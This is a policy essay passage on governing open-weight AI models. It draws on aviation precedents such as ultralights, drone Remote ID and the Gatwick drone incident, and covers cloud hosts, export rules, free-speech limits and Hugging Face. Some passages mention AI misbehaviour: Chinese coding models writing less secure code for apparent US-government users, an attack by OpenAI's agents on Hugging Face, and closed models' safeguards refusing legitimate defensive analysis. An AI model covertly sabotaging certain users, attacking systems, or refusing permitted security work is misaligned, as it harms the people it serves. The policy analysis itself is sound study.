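A power to block a release could keep an American developer from publishing dangerous weights if it applies to open-weight models and the evaluators find the danger in time. An emergency order could reach further if the final law lets the department give orders to hosts as well as developers. The department could then require hosts to stop running K3 for American customers, whatever Moonshot did. But none of these powers would apply to a private person with a copy of the weights.

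### Promoting American open weights

Other politicians want more American open-weight models. In early September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation, possibly the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, to promote the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Such a law would change who publishes weights but would not give anyone more control over them after release.

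A November report from two House committees explains the concern. In August, 60% of the tokens in American requests through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The report warns that this could "drastically understate" their use, because OpenRouter has no record of what companies run on their own machines. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token through a hosted service. One of the report's main recommendations is to build up the American alternative. Uren supports this but thinks the report is vague about the specific security risks of Chinese models.

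The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes promoting open-weight models while testing them for risk. Leading AI companies want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The paper proposes granting it to companies that promise to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. It admits that few models will be both strong enough to compete with the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. If no models meet both conditions as capabilities improve, a company would have to break its schedule or publish a model that should have failed, so the evaluators would need to be free to stop a release.

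### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what lawmakers would do with that mandate. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own authority.

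Bills that do not become law before the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. The Senate negotiations will also change, because Thune will lose the majority leadership and Cruz his committee chairmanship. The proposed duty of care could survive, but any new version will need support from different leaders. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, now helps lead a bipartisan House group on AI safety with more than two dozen members, where the bill's supporters can start seeking support.

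The FRONTIER Act was still changing in November. Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-author, had hoped a combined AI bill would get a committee hearing that month and a floor vote in December, but POLITICO reported that his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, was revising the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without him. Her version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one, expand safety incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

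## Drones and home-built aircraft, where aviation lacks a known operator

None of the American proposals of 2026 would give a regulator power over a private person with a copy of a model's weights. Aviation has unknown operators too. Some Americans legally fly unregistered aircraft, and a police officer watching a drone may not know who is flying it. The FAA regulates the smallest piloted aircraft very little as long as they stay away from other people, and it requires most drones to broadcast an ID.

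### Ultralights, which need no papers

An ultralight is a very small aircraft that one person flies for fun. Under eCFR's *Part 103—Ultralight Vehicles* (1982), it needs no registration, markings or airworthiness certificate. Its pilot needs no certificate, medical examination or experience, and may be any age. Ultralights therefore lack the certificates that tie an airliner to a known owner and operator.

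In exchange, the machine must stay small and slow. A powered ultralight must weigh less than 254 pounds (115 kg) empty, carry at most 5 US gallons of fuel and be unable to exceed 55 knots (about 100 km/h) in level flight. Its stall speed, the speed below which the wings no longer hold it up, must be 24 knots or less, which lets it land in a field. It may have only one seat, and the pilot may use it only for sport or recreation. The pilot may not fly over a crowd or the congested parts of a town, needs permission to enter the controlled airspace around busy airports, and must normally be on the ground by sunset.

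The FAA wrote these rules after a series of dangerous encounters, which it described in *Part 103-Ultralight Vehicles* (1982). In one, in April 1981, an airliner captain reported a near miss with an ultralight close to the Phoenix airport. The agency still saw no need for certificates, because someone who chooses to fly an uncertified machine alone accepts the danger, as a scuba diver does. A passenger would probably assume that the pilot was qualified, so the FAA allowed only one seat. It also limited where and when ultralights could fly, to protect everyone else.

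State and local governments asked the FAA to register ultralights to help them identify offenders. The FAA admitted that its own experience supported the request, but it left registration to ultralight groups and warned that it might regulate further if they failed. The Air Safety Foundation of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) responded in January 1983 with voluntary licensing for pilots and aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ultralight Industry Welcomes FAA Regulation*. A voluntary register is likely to miss the pilots the authorities most want to find.

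The exemption ends when an aircraft exceeds the limits. The owner of a heavier home-built aeroplane must register it and usually gets an experimental airworthiness certificate, so the FAA knows who is responsible even though no company made the aircraft. In 2004 the agency added a light-sport category, with requirements stricter than those for experimental aircraft and looser than those for ordinary ones. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023) calls this approach a "safety continuum", in which requirements increase with an aircraft's capability and the public's exposure to risk.

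### Would the same exemption suit small models?

Most proposals for regulating AI also exempt less capable models, usually defined as those trained with less than a set amount of computation. The reasons for exempting ultralights support this if the models really are weak. A model that only tidies up e-mails can do little damage, and licensing everyone who runs it would be absurd.

But the FAA's main argument was that the pilot bears most of the risk, whereas someone who misuses a model to attack a hospital's computers bears almost none. Limits on where ultralights can fly don't carry over easily either. A pilot can stay away from towns, but a model on an internet-connected computer has no comparable distance from the people it might harm.

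An ultralight's limits are also easy to check and fairly hard to evade, because an inspector can weigh the machine, measure the tank and count the seats. A model's training compute, by contrast, stays the same when someone later fine-tunes the model or connects it to better tools, even though these changes can make it more capable. Anthropic's framework adds the developer's revenue or spending, which is even less closely related to what the model can do, whereas a manufacturer's finances have no bearing on whether an aircraft is exempt.

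In *The Ultralight Vehicle* (1984), the FAA told pilots that the operator, rather than the designer, builder or kit maker, was responsible to the agency for meeting the definition of an ultralight. The operator had to meet it on every flight and at the time faced a $1,000 penalty for each violation. AOPA's *Legal Briefing* cites a pilot who flew an aerobatic display with a second person strapped to the outside of his ultralight. Without an exemption, a pilot who carries a second person may be flying an unregistered aeroplane.

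SB 1047 did nearly the opposite of the FAA's rule by placing most duties on developers. The FAA's rule is fairer to designers, who can't control what buyers do, but it works only if somebody sees the flight. Most flights are harder to notice than one at a public display with a man strapped to the outside of the aircraft.

### A hobbyist defeats the drone register

Drones brought the FAA far more hobbyists than ultralights had. The FAA estimated that there were 1.69 million recreational drones and about 727,000 commercial ones at the end of 2022, according to *Drones* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

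In December 2015 the FAA ordered the owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register. They had to provide their name and their physical, mailing and email addresses, pay $5, and mark each drone with a number from the agency. Owners who failed to register could face fines and up to three years in prison.

John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington, DC, challenged the registration rule in court without a lawyer. In 2012 Congress had said that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", meaning an unmanned aircraft that someone flies for recreation within sight. The FAA argued that it was only starting to enforce an old law requiring all aircraft to be registered. The court disagreed on 19 May 2017 and struck down the rule as it applied to hobbyists. Kavanaugh (2017) wrote in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* that "statutory interpretation does not get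 much simpler". He accepted that the register might improve safety, but said only Congress could change the law.

Congress restored the register in a defence act before the end of the year, so the FAA lacked this power over hobbyists for less than eight months. Garland (2018) noted the restoration in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* when rejecting Taylor's later challenge to the agency's wider drone rules.

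An AI law could cause the same problem if it broadly exempted hobbyists or open-source developers and their models later became dangerous, because the regulator would have to wait for the legislature to change the law. The delay did little lasting harm to drone registration, since owners could still register afterwards, but weights that developers published during such a gap would stay public.

### A number plate that broadcasts

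A registration number on a drone is of little use to someone 100 metres below it. In January 2021 the FAA issued the Remote ID rule, which requires most drones to transmit an identifier and their position by short-range radio, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver can pick up the signal. The police can then ask the FAA to match the identifier to an owner.

An operator can comply with the Remote ID rule in three ways. The first is to fly a drone with built-in Remote ID, which transmits the operator's location during the flight. The second is to fit an older drone with an add-on module, which transmits the place where the drone took off. An operator with neither may fly only at a site approved at the request of a recognised flying organisation or a school. The FAA first proposed sending the data over the internet as well, but dropped this after finding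 unexpected difficulties. The system therefore usually works only where somebody has a receiver within range.

The FAA twice delayed enforcement, first giving manufacturers three extra months, until December 2022. Operators were supposed to comply by September 2023, but the agency acknowledged that many would find this "difficult or impossible" and allowed leniency until March 2024. The FAA bases its fleet estimates on registration data, which leave out owners who never registered and so are of little use in estimating how many people ignore the rules. Drones weighing 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less are exempt from registration if flown only for recreation.

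Police could make little use of Remote ID at first. GAO found that the tribal, state and local agencies it contacted knew little about it. To find out who owned a drone, an officer had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who also helped investigate drug smuggling and typically replied within 48 hours. All seven police agencies that GAO asked said this would significantly delay their response. Some years earlier, GAO had found that FAA inspectors relied on local police, some of whom did not know what information about drones to pass on.

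Access has since improved. According to GAO's record of agency responses to its recommendations, by January 2026 the FAA had built an interface that lets authorised users look up registrations. In March 2026, more than five years after the Remote ID rule, the FAA showed police officers an application that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and had no direct access to the data.

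### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Companies that deliver parcels or inspect power lines want to fly drones farther than the operator can see. The FAA has allowed these flights case by case. In August 2025 it proposed general rules, known as Part 108, that would require operator certification, remote identification and ways to avoid other aircraft, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule* (2026).

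Under the proposal, a piloted aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to these drones in many places, though not around airports or over the most densely populated areas. This would give pilots a reason to broadcast. Many commenters objected that the rules would be confusing or dangerous.

The White House wanted a final rule by 1 February 2026. A government shutdown and the reopening of comments in January delayed it, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. Pete Meachum, the Transportation Department's chief of staff, said the secretary had wanted a full discussion before committing the department to particular technology. The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July, and Congress's deadline for issuing it was 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

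Part 108 would give companies a reason to identify themselves, because in return they could routinely fly drones over long distances. An AI regulator has less to offer someone who already has the weights and can run them without permission.

### Gatwick, December 2018

On the evening of 19 December 2018, staff at Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport, reported drones near the runway. The airport stopped flights, and further sightings kept the runway closed until the morning of 21 December. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting about 140,000 passengers. EasyJet estimated its loss at about £15 million.

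Sussex Police arrested a local couple, released them without charge, and later agreed to pay them about £200,000 in compensation and legal costs. The force closed its investigation in September 2019 after spending about £790,000 without identifying an operator. A senior officer had acknowledged early on that there might never have been a drone, although the police considered many of the witnesses credible.

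The airport could not ground the aircraft it was worried about, so it grounded the airlines' planes instead. The airlines had done nothing wrong, but they had staff in the terminal and would obey. Similarly, in June 2026 Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone because it could not tell which customers were foreign. A regulator that cannot find the operator of a dangerous open-weight model may end up restricting the companies it can find.

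Britain did not yet require drone owners to register. A register alone would probably not have solved the case, because the police had no drone to check for a registration number. They could have used Remote ID to find a careless operator, but someone who meant to close an airport would have flown without it.

Even a confirmed drone can be hard to stop. In the United States, local police are usually the first to respond near an airport, but GAO reported in March 2024 that only some federal agencies had authority to use counter-drone technology, and only in certain situations. Bringing down a drone can also be dangerous, since wreckage falls to the ground and jamming the drone's radio link may interfere with other equipment.

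### Drones built from parts

The closest aviation equivalent to a published model is a home-built drone. The builder buys a frame, motors, a battery and a small computer, then installs free flight software such as ArduPilot, which keeps the drone stable and can steer it along a programmed route. Anyone may copy and change the software. Its developers don't know who uses it and cannot withdraw the copies, so they are in much the same position as Moonshot with Kimi K3.

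Remote ID relies heavily on manufacturers, because a drone built to transmit requires little effort from its owner. Someone who builds a drone for fun is both manufacturer and operator. That person can comply by fitting a module or flying at an approved site, but can also do neither, because the drone flies just as well without a module. Built-in safeguards in an open-weight model have the same weakness, since they depend on the user leaving them in place.

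The comparison makes open weights look somewhat safer than they are. ArduPilot can fly a drone, but the harm depends on what the drone carries and where it goes. A model's weights may contain the dangerous skill, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software. Each extra drone also needs more parts and assembly, whereas a copy of the weights takes only storage. But a model as large as Kimi K3 needs far more expensive hardware than a home-built drone does.

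### What aviation can do because aircraft are visible

A drone has to enter airspace that other people use or watch. It may be hard to identify, but witnesses can see it, radar may detect it, and it must eventually land or run out of power. By contrast, someone can use a model to write an attack program on a private computer without anyone else noticing.

Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID may help the FBI distinguish drones with a known operator from unregistered ones that may have a criminal purpose. The absence of a Remote ID signal is enough to make a drone over a stadium suspicious, so the system helps a little even against people who refuse to use it. A law could require every copy of an AI model to report its identity, but a copy that did not report would give no visible sign that it existed.

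| Aviation's remedy | How it depends on physical flight | What happens with a privately run model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on weight, seats and speed | An inspector can examine the aircraft | An inspector must first find the copy, then test what it can do |
| Remote ID | People can notice a drone that is not transmitting | Nobody can notice a copy that is not reporting |
| No-fly zones | The aircraft has to approach a known place | A computer's owner can block connections but often can't tell which model is behind them |
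| Interception | Police can follow, jam or catch the drone | A defender can stop an attack, but the copy remains |
| Registration and penalties | Witnesses and receivers help to catch violators | The law can apply, but the authorities have few chances to catch anyone |

Registration and penalties are the parts of aviation licensing that depend least on physical flight. A hospital or bank would probably register its models if the law required it, for the same reason that most businesses pay their taxes. Identity checks on people who rent computing power could identify some operators who would not register on their own. Neither measure would do much about a criminal with suitable hardware at home.

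Using a private model to attack another person's computer leaves traces. The victim may record and block the attack, and investigators may trace the connection to a suspect. But they usually have to work back from the damage, and the attacker may be in another country. Sussex Police failed to find a drone operator even though the operator of a small drone is normally within a few kilometres of it.

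## Model hosts and cloud providers as operators that can still be licensed

A regulator can't see models running on private computers, but most users of the largest open-weight models probably don't own a computer that could run them, so they send their requests to a host. The host has an address, paying customers and a business it could lose, and a regulator could treat it as the operator, much as the FAA treats an airline. Download sites such as Hugging Face would also have to obey a regulator's order, but they are a weaker point of control because they hand over the weights and don't see how people use them.

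### The export rule of January 2025

The United States has already written one licensing rule for model weights. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule that tightened controls on advanced AI chips and added a new control on weights. BIS said it feared that better models would help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and would aid powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance. For example, a model trained on biological or chemical data might give a would-be weapon maker protocols and troubleshooting advice.

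The BIS export control applied to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). BIS used training compute as a stand-in for performance, and Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold over time. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence, but companies from the United States and 18 close partners could send them almost anywhere without one if the recipient kept them in a sufficiently secure facility. This exception did not cover exports to China, Russia and other countries of concern. BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained on chips covered by its rules, though Gibson Dunn doubted that it could enforce this abroad.

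The rule did not cover published weights, because BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. The exemption is also consistent with American export regulations, which, as LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains, generally exclude software that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction.

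As a result, an American developer could not send its best weights to one company in China, but it could publish them for everyone, including that company. BIS also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there was little reason to steal a model when a better one was free. This exemption was logical, but it let foreign developers narrow the American rule by publishing stronger models. If BIS had been enforcing the rule in July 2026, the publication of Kimi K3 would have exempted every weaker closed American model.

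### Neither enforced nor repealed

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the rule's burden on American companies and the offence to dozens of countries it placed in a second tier. Officials told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement.

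But BIS did not complete the repeal. On 26 February 2026 it sent the White House a draft that would have rescinded parts of the rule, and by 13 March it had withdrawn the draft, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 12 May the GAO, answering a question from Senator Elizabeth Warren, found that the export rule was still legally in effect. In the same decision, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026), the GAO found that the blanket refusal to enforce was itself a new rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

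The GAO's finding did not restart enforcement. Still, the law firm Pillsbury advises exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to pursue a violation. A later administration could therefore review exports that this one chose to ignore. The rule never applied to published weights, so developers of open-weight models do not face this risk when they publish them.

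### Free speech and permission to publish

A law requiring a licence to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects speech from government censorship, and American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech.

The leading dispute began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. The government classed encryption software as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish it. A district court agreed with him that his code was a form of expression. The appeals court distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which instructs a machine, and did not extend protection to object code. The case never reached the Supreme Court and set no binding precedent. In 2000 another appeals court held that source code has First Amendment protection, but that judges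 must also consider what the code does.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude from these cases that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms but not weights, because engineers discuss algorithms, while nobody can read trillions of numbers as a message. They admit that a critic could call a language model's functional and expressive parts inseparable. Researchers also publish weights so that colleagues can study them, which makes publication more like academic exchange than the comparison with object code suggests. No court has settled the question.

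Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme could survive even if weights count as speech. A direct government ban on publication is presumptively unconstitutional unless the danger is direct, immediate and irreparable, but courts are more tolerant of an approval process with procedural safeguards for the applicant. Congress would have to create it, because courts are unlikely to let an agency find such a large power in an old statute. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on advanced AI, so his optimism about the courts calls for some caution.

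A ban on Chinese models would raise the separate issue of what Americans may receive, because the Supreme Court has protected the right to receive even foreign propaganda. Rules for companies that run models for paying customers probably carry less constitutional risk, because they regulate a commercial service. An order against a download site would carry a risk between these two, since the site's business is distributing what other people publish.

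### How much hardware a model needs

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory while the model runs, and quick answers require the fast memory on specialised chips. The amount of memory needed depends on how precisely the file records each parameter. At 4 bits each, a common compressed format, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need ten chips.

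The published files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes by Willison's figure. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, which suggests that Moonshot stored most of the weights at 4 bits and some parts more precisely. The files need twelve H200s, but server makers usually install these chips in groups of eight, so the practical minimum is two servers with sixteen chips in total. The spare memory holds the text the model is working on.

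| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Two servers with eight H200s each |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB | One data-centre chip |
| Larger Apertus model | 70 billion | 35 GB | One high-end graphics processor |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 10.5 GB | A home computer with 16 GB of suitable memory |

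K3 does mostly have operators that a government could license. Renting sixteen chips at $2 per chip per hour costs about $770 a day. A company or a criminal gang can easily afford that, but either would normally rent from a cloud provider that has its payment details. The Manhattan Institute names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that run open-weight models for customers. Universities and large firms may own suitable servers, and they are also easy to find. A patient hobbyist could keep most of K3 on a disk and wait much longer for each answer, which might be enough for a single question but not for a long cyberattack.

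The operator of gpt-oss-20b may be anyone with a good home computer. The model is much less capable than K3, but developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models. In OpenAI's biology tests, for example, gpt-oss-120b generally beat DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which have roughly six and nine times as many parameters but did not get the same extra training.

Estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by several months are based on the best open-weight models of any size. The same ability takes longer to reach models that can run on a home computer. A regulator that controls hosts could gain that extra time as well, but the published estimates don't show how long it would be.

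### MacCarthy's case for a ban that hosts must obey

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a government can enforce a ban on a published model. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes banning open-weight models as a class but wants the government to test them along with closed ones and outlaw any that fail. He writes that to use an outlawed model, people would have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on the servers of a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach.

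Amodei objected to banning Chinese models because attackers are rarely legitimate American businesses. MacCarthy quotes a similar point from the AI reporter Tony Peng and compares it with the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. But governments ban guns, pirated films and child sexual abuse material even though some people ignore the law. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground, and ordinary companies and users would not want to use it there.

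Amodei and MacCarthy disagree less than this suggests, since both want mandatory tests for open and closed models. Amodei was answering a proposal to ban models because they were Chinese, whereas MacCarthy would ban models that failed a test. They differ on what to do once a dangerous model is public. Amodei's preferred measures, such as chip controls and safety testing, all apply before that point.

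### Foreign hosts, file sharing and private servers

An American ban would remove K3 from American clouds but not from Moonshot's own service in Beijing. According to SiliconANGLE, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models, which would make it hard for Americans to pay them. An attacker in a third country could still buy access. MacCarthy accepts this and calls companies and customers outside American jurisdiction the real enforcement problem.

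He would respond by cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. He would also require any model sold in the United States to pass American safety tests, which would give Beijing something to negotiate for. Some signs suggest that China might restrict open weights for its own reasons. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the Chinese government may introduce "tiered governance" for them. But the foundation also describes open weights as part of China's national strategy, because they support its chip industry and spread Chinese technical standards abroad. Beijing may therefore be willing to hold back the most dangerous models but not to give up open release.

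File sharing is a bigger problem for MacCarthy's argument than he acknowledges. People can get weights from each other instead of from a company, as they did in 2023 when they shared the first LLaMA over BitTorrent. K3 is a very large file, but a home connection of 100 megabits a second could download it in about 35 hours. A ban would have the most effect in the first hours after release, before many people had copies to share.

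Hugging Face would also find it hard to remove every version of a banned model. It can automatically recognise an exact copy of a file, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the new file won't match. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on the site derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. If a court or agency banned one Qwen model, the site could search for derivatives whose makers had named it as their starting point, but anyone who wanted to keep a derivative online could leave that out.

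Someone with sixteen chips in a private building does not need a platform or a cloud provider. Amodei's objection applies most strongly to such people, who include foreign intelligence services and wealthy criminal groups. It applies less to an amateur who wants a model's help because he lacks expertise. Such an amateur is unlikely to own a small data centre or know how to run one, so a ban on hosts could deny him the largest models until something similar fits on his own machine. That benefit would be worthwhile, though probably temporary.

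### What cloud providers know about their customers

A government could require hosts to know who is using a model instead of banning the model. Microsoft proposed this in 2023 as part of its plan for licensed data centres, and SB 1047 would have required identity records for the largest customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. The department had not finalised the proposal when BIS issued its export rule a year later.

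The export rule dealt with cloud customers indirectly. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in other countries because they could not buy the chips. Under the rule, data centres could receive chips on easier terms only if they did not rent AI computing to customers from countries of concern. BIS stopped enforcing that condition along with the rest of the rule.

An older restriction still gives hosts a limited duty. According to LawAI, American companies and individuals need a licence before they knowingly support the making of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the military intelligence work of certain countries. "Support" includes any contract or service that they know may help. A host that discovered a customer using K3 to design a biological weapon would already have to stop serving that customer. But the duty depends on what the host knows, so a company that asks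 its customers few questions is less likely to break the law.

How much a host can know depends on what it sells. If a customer sends requests to a ready-made K3 service, the host can read every request, refuse dangerous ones and close the account. If the customer rents only the chips and loads the weights itself, the provider knows the name on the account and how much computing it uses, but usually can't tell which model is running without inspecting the rented machine. Identity checks would give investigators a name to start from in both cases, but like Remote ID for drones, they work best on people with no reason to hide, because a criminal can pay through a shell company or someone else's account.

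Users would lose some privacy under these checks. Hospitals and governments often choose open-weight models so that no outside company sees their data, and they would lose much of that advantage if hosts had to read requests for signs of danger. Checking only identities would be less intrusive, but the host would still have a record of who uses which models. An employer, a thief or a hostile government might want that record.

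Compliance would also be harder for small hosts than for Amazon. The Manhattan Institute credits competition among hosts with pushing the price of open-weight models toward the cost of computing. If identity checks forced the smaller companies out, customers would pay more and depend on the few firms that already dominate cloud computing. A rule could exempt small customers and models that have passed a safety test, but someone would then split a large job among many small accounts.

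The Centre for Future Generations suggests that developers might one day release some weights only to verified users. Hosts could help by checking credentials and keeping the files on their own servers. A security team could then use a powerful model without refusals that block legitimate work. Hugging Face ran into such refusals during the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to the Manhattan Institute, safeguards on the leading closed models blocked the company's requests for help in analysing the attack, so it finished the analysis with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A strict rule for hosts that made no exception for defenders would block the same kind of work, and a ban on Chinese weights would have denied Hugging Face the model it used.

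### Keeping Chinese models off government computers

The CHINA FIREWALL Act applies to an operator that Congress certainly controls, the federal government itself. It would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Representative Josh Gottheimer announced it on 18 September 2026 together with the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk reports that he and Nick LaLota formally introduced the first bill on 1 October, and that it went to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. (Gottheimer did not formally introduce the second until 10 November.)

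The purchasing ban could matter more than the ban on devices. A software company that wanted federal customers would have to find out which models its product uses and be ready to prove it. This would give the government a partial record of where Chinese weights are running, something no American agency appears to have now. Private users would notice no change unless their suppliers decided that maintaining two versions of a product was too much trouble.

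Some evidence supports treating government users as a special case. The Manhattan Institute cites tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told the user worked for the US government. It also says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden flaw. The tests give an agency a good reason to avoid these models for sensitive work, but they don't show that every Chinese model is unsafe for every task.

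A ban based on nationality is hard to apply to derivative models. Anysphere, an American company, built its coding model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and people could reasonably disagree about whether such a model is still Chinese after enough further training. The ban would also protect American developers from cheaper competitors, whether or not the American models were safer. The bill would do little direct harm to privacy because it concerns the government's own equipment and suppliers.

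### Hugging Face under Nvidia

Hugging Face is the main site for downloading open-weight models. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the site open, The Next Web reported. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face's downloads in the year to February 2026 and American models 36.5%, according to the Manhattan Institute.

A regulator could learn more about who is downloading a model from Hugging Face than from any other company. The site can require an account, record downloads, restrict access to a model or remove it. But users can go elsewhere, such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China. If Hugging Face had to collect verified names, it would also hold a list of people who had downloaded controversial models, most of them for ordinary research. Some users would move to foreign sites just to stay off that list, and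 American authorities would then know less about who downloads models than they did before.

The purchase gives the American government more leverage over the site, because Nvidia needs export licences for its most valuable products and would find it hard to defy an order about a dangerous model. The government could also make a private request instead of publishing an order, which would leave the developer of the removed model little chance to object.

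Nvidia has reason to resist takedowns because it sells more chips when more people run models. MacCarthy says it helped lead the campaign that kept open weights out of the White House reviews. As the owner of Hugging Face, it would also control the site through which rival chipmakers reach many of the same developers. It could favour models that run best on its own chips without removing any others, and a licence for download sites would make it harder for a competitor to start a rival site.
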